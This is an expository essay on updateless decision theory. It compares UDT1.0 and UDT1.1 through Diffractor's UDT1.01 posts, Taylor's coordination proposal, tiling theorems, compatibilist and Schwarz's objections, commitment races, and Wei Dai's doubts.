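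Diffractor takes a further simplification from Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent considers a set of possible environments and plans for the worst of them. When such an agent updates on a history h, it keeps three things:

- the probability of reaching h;
- the environment from h onwards;
- the expected utility from the cases in which h does not occur, weighted by their probability.

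The agent judges a choice by multiplying the first of these quantities by the utility it expects from h onwards, then adding the third. It therefore still counts the branches it is not in, and its earlier self agrees with its choice. To calculate the first and third, it needs to know what its policy does where h does not occur, but not what the policy does after h.

Diffractor suggests estimating these quantities directly instead of working out the whole policy elsewhere. A person may have learned that keeping secrets usually benefits them without being able to list every situation where a reputation for discretion helps. An agent could record how much each future action affects its present expected utility without tracking why. This would reduce the description from about |A| × |O|^(2n+1) numbers to about |A| × |O|^n, apart from possible constant factors. In the five-step example, that is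 64 numbers instead of 4,096.

The new figure is still exponential in the number of steps. If the agent could sort its possible futures into a manageable number of similar groups, it could learn one estimate per group, and the description might grow only polynomially. Diffractor did not know a principled way to choose the groups.

### Questions the earlier self never considered

An agent that consults its past beliefs needs them to cover situations it had not thought about at the time. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* proposes storing those beliefs as a procedure that can answer new questions. If someone asks about the trillionth digit of π, the agent runs its old procedure on the question instead of searching an old list.

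The procedure must not do so much new computation that it becomes, in effect, a later self. Diffractor lets its computing time grow only in proportion to the length of the question. The number one trillion takes 13 digits to write, so the procedure has only slightly more time for the trillionth digit of π than for the thousandth. It cannot calculate the trillionth digit in that time, so in the mathematical version of counterfactual mugging it still treats both parities as possible, and the agent pays. It can calculate the third digit immediately, so the agent refuses to pay when the problem uses that digit. This rule gives more time to questions that take longer to state, whereas Demski's single stopping time must suit every question in a problem.

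One reader thought the important question was whether the agent could trust that Omega had not done the calculation beforehand and would really have paid. This reader considered the difficulty of the calculation irrelevant.

An ordinary logical inductor cannot answer questions in this way, because the price of each statement may depend on the prices of all the others. Diffractor imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where statements of length n occupy floor n. Traders carry money upwards and bet on each floor. Their bets can depend on current and past prices on that floor and the floors below, but not on prices higher up. The inductor can then price a new statement by solving a finite number of finite problems, without computing its beliefs about all of mathematics.

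This design caused three difficulties that *UDT1.01* leaves open:

- Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01 relies on traders who correct the price of a short statement by looking at the prices of longer ones, which the hotel forbids.
- Traders can push prices to extremes with very little money, so the inductor may report that the agent's actions have a large influence in far too many situations. An auction that made traders pay heavily for such claims might prevent this, but Diffractor had not worked out how to run one.
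- Early beliefs about extremely long statements will be unreliable whatever the design, so their influence has to fall quickly enough for a distant later self to ignore them.

According to its index, *UDT1.01* was to present an algorithm in the eighth of ten posts. The index lists only the first five, and the rest do not seem to have been published. The published posts describe the algorithm's main parts but do not include the full version or the proof of its claimed advantage.

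### Coordinating local decisions by random changes

In a comment on Diffractor's first post, Jessica Taylor linked to *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, which contains her result about causal agents, and to an older proposal for coordinating local decisions by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods explore a large set of possibilities at random, following rules that make better ones turn up more often.

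Taylor's proposal covers games in which every player has the same payoff, so it also fits an updateless agent with one player at each history. The players take part in many practice rounds before the real one. They begin with random actions and then repeat these steps:

1. A shared random number selects one player.
2. That player looks at the utility U that everyone received in the last round. With probability e^(α(u_min − U)), it replaces its action with one drawn at random. Here u_min is a lower bound on the utility, and α is a positive number.
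3. Everyone else repeats their last action.

A player is therefore less likely to change its action when the last result was good. Unlike gradient ascent, the process sometimes moves from a locally optimal policy to a worse one, so it may later reach a better one.

Taylor proved that, in the long run, the probability of each combination of actions is proportional to e^(αU). In the proof, moves in opposite directions balance because a combination with a higher utility is more common, but the players leave it less often by the same factor. A designer can make the long-run expected utility as close as desired to the best possible by choosing a large enough α.

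The price of a large α is a long wait. In the coin game, with u_min = 0 and utility in dollars, the figures are:

| α | Long-run probability of $20 on both sides | Average rounds to get there from $10 on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | about 15 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | about 600 |
| 1 | 99.995% | about 88,000 |

A commenter pointed out that there is little exploration when α is high. Taylor replied that she was trying to solve the theoretical problem, not find a practical algorithm. She also noted that the method does not extend to players with different goals, because it leads to mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

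She proved that her process escapes poor local optima in the long run, whereas Diffractor only expects such optima to be uncommon. But each round of her process requires the utility of a complete policy, while UDT1.01 needs only an estimate of how one action affects expected utility. In the environment that rewards only π\*, the players would also have nothing to guide them, so they would change their actions at random until they happened to reach π\*.

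## Whether an agent should be held to a policy chosen from its prior

The difficulty of finding the best policy matters only if the agent should follow it. The main reason to think the agent should is that an agent with a different rule would often want to change that rule in advance.

### The argument from self-modification

Suppose an agent that updates on what it observes can edit its own code before Omega tosses the coin in counterfactual mugging. Without the edit, it will refuse to pay on heads. But before the toss it expects to do better if it pays on heads, so by its own calculation it should edit itself to do so. An updateless agent gains nothing from the edit, because it pays anyway.

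Dai called the property that the first agent lacks *self-endorsement*. An agent has it if, given the power to adopt any decision theory, it would keep its own. Dai suggested the term in the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), after Sylvester Kollin objected that agents who update need not be inconsistent. Kollin had in mind *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts its later choices and makes only plans it will carry out. A sophisticated agent knows that it will refuse Omega, plans accordingly and never departs from its plan. Philosophers often call such an agent dynamically consistent, even though it would prefer to bind itself if it could.

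Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself in Dai's sense, but thought this could depend on how one interprets the theory. He also doubted that needing commitments is a fault. Soto had defined a theory as stable if agents who follow it always act as they would have committed to act, and Kollin pointed out that using stability as a test of rationality comes close to assuming the conclusion.

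The argument also shows only that the agent wants a policy chosen with the beliefs it has when it edits its code. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, it no longer wants the edit, and a causal agent stops wanting it as soon as Omega has made its prediction. So the argument supports committing to a policy as soon as the agent can, but it does not show that the agent should defer to beliefs from before that moment.

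An agent that can rewrite all its code can set all its responses together, so the argument favours UDT1.1. If a UDT1.0 agent foresaw that its two copies would both choose A, then before the copies received their numbers, it would want to rewrite its code with a policy that made them choose different options.

### Theorems about agents that keep their own rule

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues turned this argument into theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. In their model, some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent's responses to other observations. Each of these actions has a harmless look-alike. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the look-alike is to pretend to use the iron so well that no observer can tell.

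Every policy then has an *effective* version, which replaces each self-modifying action with its look-alike and includes the forced responses directly. A policy and its effective version produce the same outward behaviour. The first theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent's expected utility can depend on whether it walks east, but not on the kind of processor it runs on.

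Under this assumption, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, because the effective version of that policy is also a candidate and is worth as much. In counterfactual mugging, for example, rewiring yourself to pay on heads is no better than pretending to rewire yourself and paying on heads.

Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response, so the agent never has to trust a later decision it cannot predict. Realistic agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had argued that a theory of self-trust should allow for this, a requirement they called the *Vingean principle*. UDT1.0 fits the principle better because the agent considers one output while uncertain about the others.

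The second theorem covers UDT1.0 but needs an extra assumption. Any policy that is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy must also look at least as good when the agent considers the policy's actions one at a time. The coin game with prizes of $10 and $20 violates this if the agent takes $10 on each side because it expects to take $10 on the other. Taking $20 on both sides is the better policy, but taking $20 on either side looks worse when considered alone. Demski and colleagues admit that the result depends too heavily on this assumption, since the agent trusts itself only because they have ruled out its coordination problems.

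In the third theorem, the agent does not know what its other outputs will be, only that it will choose them by UDT1.0. The proof needs these conditions as well:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Its value equals that of the look-alike action combined with the forced response.
- The agent is certain that the best response to one observation, considered alone, remains the best when it coordinates that response with another.
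- The agent expects its choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option, before it knows which option that is.

Demski and colleagues compare the last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also call the limits on self-modification severe, but expect future work could relax them.

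An agent with no reason to modify itself may still have a poor policy. Suppose an agent in the coin game is sure that it will take $10 on both sides. It would not want an edit that changed only one response, because its choices would no longer match, but it would want an edit that changed both. The theorem's conditions exclude this game, but the example shows that an agent may endorse its own rule only because it has few edits to choose from.

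UDT1.1 therefore has the simpler guarantee, but Demski and colleagues prefer to develop UDT1.0 because it better represents an agent that thinks as it goes and does not have to condition on policies that may be infinitely long.

### Good policies and good actions

A *compatibilist* can accept everything in the argument from self-modification and still keep the $100. On this view, updateless theories are about which policy is best, while causal and evidential theories are about which action is best now. Demski took the philosopher Daniel Herrmann to hold this view, based on conversations with him. William MacAskill, another philosopher, made a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. A causal decision theorist can say that it is right to defect and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

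Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, separates choosing an action, choosing a policy and designing an agent. If these are separate questions, the difficulty of searching over policies matters to a designer, or to an agent deciding what to commit to, but not to someone whom Omega has already asked for money. Compatibilism therefore favours neither version of UDT as a guide to action. For choosing a policy, it supports comparing candidates as UDT1.1 does, but not necessarily using an early prior.

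Demski has argued against this division. He thinks compatibilists define a decision problem too narrowly, as a set of beliefs and a list of available actions. That definition is enough for an adviser who meets someone at the moment of choice, but a designer needs to know how a decision procedure performs across the whole problem, including every point where its output affects the outcome. In counterfactual mugging, its output matters on heads, when Omega asks for the money, and on tails, when Omega predicts whether it would pay. A procedure that pays does better on average over the whole problem than one that refuses.

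He illustrates the difference with the *Smoking Lesion*, in which a genetic condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. An agent that knows it follows this theory knows that it will smoke whether or not it has the condition, so the statistics about other people do not apply to it. The standard description therefore gives such an agent false beliefs about itself. Because these beliefs are coherent, the mistake cannot be found from a list of the agent's beliefs and options, only by working out what the procedure would do.

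To exclude such cases, Demski requires an agent's beliefs to be *calibrated*, and considers two definitions. The first requires the agent's probabilities to be accurate given what it has observed, so an agent that sees heads may be certain of heads even though Omega also consults it in an imagined case. UDT performs best on average under this definition. The second also counts the imagined cases, so an agent that seems to see heads must allow that it might be inside Omega's simulation. It can then update, reason causally and still pay, as in Taylor's model.

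Demski prefers the first definition because it seems to cover more problems, but he allows that the two might be equally general. He also concedes that UDT needs somebody to supply a prior, whereas causal and evidential theories need only the agent's present beliefs, plus causal information in the causal case. No single prior makes UDT optimal in every problem.

His final argument is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so judging each decision alone ignores the purpose that makes them one agent's decisions. But he does not conclude that every agent must pay Omega. An agent's purpose may be to do well in whichever world turns out to be real, and such an agent learns which world it cares about when it learns how the coin landed. The argument supports judging whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, but does not settle how much an agent should update.

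### Doing well and acting rationally

Wolfgang Schwarz denies that an act is rational just because agents who would do it are more successful. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he explains why he found Yudkowsky and Soares's paper unconvincing when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. His objection to functional decision theory also applies to any other theory that tells an agent to pay Omega.

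In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never face a similar threat again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz answers that you have already received one and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

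Whether paying or refusing looks more successful depends on the comparison. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do better. Those who refuse may do better if the comparison includes how often each kind of person is threatened. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should count both how it does once threatened and how often it is threatened, but he does not think the engineer's answer determines which act is rational. A commenter replied that situations in which causal agents do better are either impossible or less likely than the others. Schwarz said that he had meant fallible predictors, so none of his cases was impossible. He would rather compare theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how an agent came to face them.

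Even a comparison of policies does not always favour refusing. Suppose the blackmailer predicts correctly 99% of the time and threatens only people expected to pay. A person whose policy is to pay loses an average of $0.99. A person whose policy is to refuse faces ruin 1% of the time, which is an average loss of $10 if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000, so an updateless agent would pay. Refusing would be the better policy only if ruin were as bad as losing less than $99, or if the blackmailer were more reliable.

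Schwarz also suggests that a designer could change what agents care about instead of how they decide. His example is a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose the woman cares about both sentences equally. If her clone stays silent, her silence reduces the total from ten years to two. If her clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. A causal agent who cares about both sentences equally can therefore stay silent without evaluating a policy.

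One of Schwarz's technical complaints affects UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 differently. He asks whether an agent that imagines its decision theory giving a different answer to one problem may hold its answers to other problems fixed. If not, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. UDT1.0 needs its mathematical intuition module to settle this, whereas each candidate policy in UDT1.1 already specifies every answer. But his main objection favours neither version, because he denies that the best policy determines which act is rational.

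### Keeping a commitment to a past self

A 2026 proposal treats updateless behaviour as loyalty to one's past self to try to settle this dispute. The agent makes one general commitment, as early as it can, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. The proposal compares this to getting up early because you told yourself to the night before. On this view, a person can pay Omega and still agree with Schwarz that paying is not the rational choice at that moment.

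The author tests the idea on a version of MacAskill's *Bomb* problem. You must take one of two boxes. You can see a live bomb in the left one, and the right one will cover your home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box if it expected you to take the right one, and otherwise left that box empty. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Before the prediction, committing to the left box carries a tiny chance of burning to death, while committing to the right box makes the cleaning nearly certain. If you think the tiny risk is worth taking, you should commit to the left box. But if the bomb is there anyway, the gamble has already failed, and keeping the commitment means dying.

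The proposal makes that choice easier to understand, but it does not show why a person should remain loyal when doing so leaves them so much worse off. Its author thinks a full justification would need claims about alternate realities or the nature of computation, which the proposal is meant to avoid. The proposal also does not specify what the general commitment includes. A commitment to the best complete plan would match UDT1.1, but an agent that asked in each situation what single response it should have promised could repeat UDT1.0's coordination failures.

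### When the prior is poor

Wyeth argues that an agent with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never discover its errors, and that updatelessness makes this danger much worse. He asks how far back the agent should go to find the prior that governs it. If it goes back to before its own creation, it knows nothing about the universe except what it can work out by pure reason. If it also keeps its early beliefs about mathematics, it might follow a bad strategy forever "simply because it at one point was wrong about math".

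A common reply is that an updateless agent can learn. Yudkowsky made this reply to Soto's post, saying that learning means reacting to new information as the agent's past self would have wanted, and that the agent needs to avoid information only if somebody punishes it for knowing. Soto agreed, and accepted that he had perhaps caricatured updateless agents as scared of information. He said the difficulty is deciding which future actions should depend on which future facts, because the agent has to decide this using the beliefs it is trying to improve.

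Demski and colleagues give an example in which the agent can safely learn. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely. It then offers counterfactual mugging with the same coin, asking for $10 if the coin lands heads. Suppose that on tails Omega pays $100 if the agent would have paid after seeing those same practice tosses. The best policy is then to pay only if the probability of heads, given the practice tosses, is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row that probability is 9/10, so the agent pays. After ten it is 11/12, so the agent refuses.

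If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, the best policy is to pay even after ten heads. In the first version, the updateless agent uses the evidence because Omega also uses it to make its prediction. More generally, an updateless agent acts as though it had updated whenever its choice has a negligible effect on other branches and on their probabilities. Influence measures are one attempt to quantify that effect.

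This reply works best when the prior is broad and the agent understands how Omega predicts. It is harder to apply to an agent that learns by thinking, such as a logical inductor, because its first beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues treat the agent's entire state of belief as its observation, but a sentence describing that state is far longer than any sentence to which the inductor has yet assigned a probability. They outline a modified inductor by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this problem, and conjecture that a version of UDT1.0 would work with it under further conditions. They do not yet know how to make the agent use the results of its thinking whenever that would help.

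### Agents with different priors

Soto's objection is more serious when several agents are involved. In the game of *Chicken*, each player can be aggressive or yield. Suppose that if one is aggressive and the other yields, the aggressive player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they get 5 each, and if both are aggressive, they get −20 each. A player who thinks the other will yield with probability q expects 30q − 20 from committing to aggression and 5q from committing to yielding, so aggression is better if q is above 0.8.

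If two players with separately formed priors both start with q = 0.9, each expects 7 from aggression and 4.5 from yielding. Both commit to aggression, the best policy by their own priors, and each gets −20. Waiting to see what the other does would avoid the collision, but a player known to wait gives the other a reason to commit first. Soto calls this a *commitment race*. UDT1.1 does not prevent it, because its search coordinates the responses of one agent and not the priors of two, so the objection favours neither UDT1.0 nor UDT1.1.

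Soto doubts that greater intelligence would remove the problem. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of yourself. Similarly, more capable agents would find better ways to cooperate, but also to exploit one another.

One participant in the same discussion proposed that agents be updateless about observations but update on everything they calculate. An agent would then never be penalised for thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in many ordinary cases where others predict its behaviour. It would lose money in mathematical versions of counterfactual mugging, which the participant thought would be rare. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation is not sharp, and that other agents might still exploit the chance to commit before they calculate. Under the proposal, an agent would keep its prior over possible worlds but could correct its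 mathematical errors, and it could use either version of UDT.

Another response is *open-minded updatelessness*, which lets an agent revise the prior by which it judges policies as its understanding grows. A defender argued that if the agent knows a specific reason why this openness could harm it, such as another agent's threat to punish it, the approach can itself recommend being less open. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argued, expecting harm would be arbitrary. A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* raised a further difficulty with the mathematical mugging. The commenter expected that, in the imagined case where the digit is even, the agent would eventually discover this, but was unsure whether the puzzle should allow it.

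Wyeth prefers to let an evidential agent choose its commitments using everything it currently knows. Like UDT1.1, such an agent compares policies, but it judges them by its present beliefs. It would do well in problems like Newcomb's if it had anticipated them. But if it can rewrite itself as soon as it is created, it may still commit to a policy while it knows almost nothing. Wyeth allows that a carefully designed prior might make nearly every commitment look bad to the agent until it becomes wiser.

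### Dai's doubts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai himself wrote that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track. It had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems together, and he had not expected the remaining ones to stay open so long.

Some of his doubts concern what the agent values. UDT's utility function covers whole histories of the world, so it cannot express *indexical* values, which depend on which person in the world is you. Suppose someone is about to be copied and can have either $1 go to copy 1 or $2 go to copy 2. The person may prefer the second option before the copying, but copy 1 may later prefer the first because it wants money for itself. People seem to have values like this. A reader who works on infra-Bayesianism replied that it makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies,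 so the later disagreement is a failure of rationality, much like hyperbolic discounting. This reply again relies on the argument from self-modification.

Another objection to that argument involves a large population in which 99% of agents follow UDT, 1% follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell them apart. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the UDT agents all choose alike, they do best to cooperate, and they average 2.97. The causal agents defect and average 4.96. A causal agent in this population would lose by adopting UDT, so Dai asked on what basis UDT counts as an improvement.

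One reader answered that it is always profitable to be in a position where others wrongly believe your choices match theirs. Another said that the UDT agents do worse because they belong to the larger of two groups that each coordinate internally. Dai pointed out that reversing the proportions does not reverse the advantage. If only 1% of the agents used UDT, they would earn 0.03 on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they would defect and do no better than anyone else. The example shows that whether an agent wants to become updateless depends on the population it lives in. It gives no reason to prefer UDT1.0 or UDT1.1, because all the UDT agents face the same decision.

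The same infra-Bayesian reader also thought that priors are subjective and that none is best in every universe, since each favours agents in the worlds it gives the most weight. Dai said he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.
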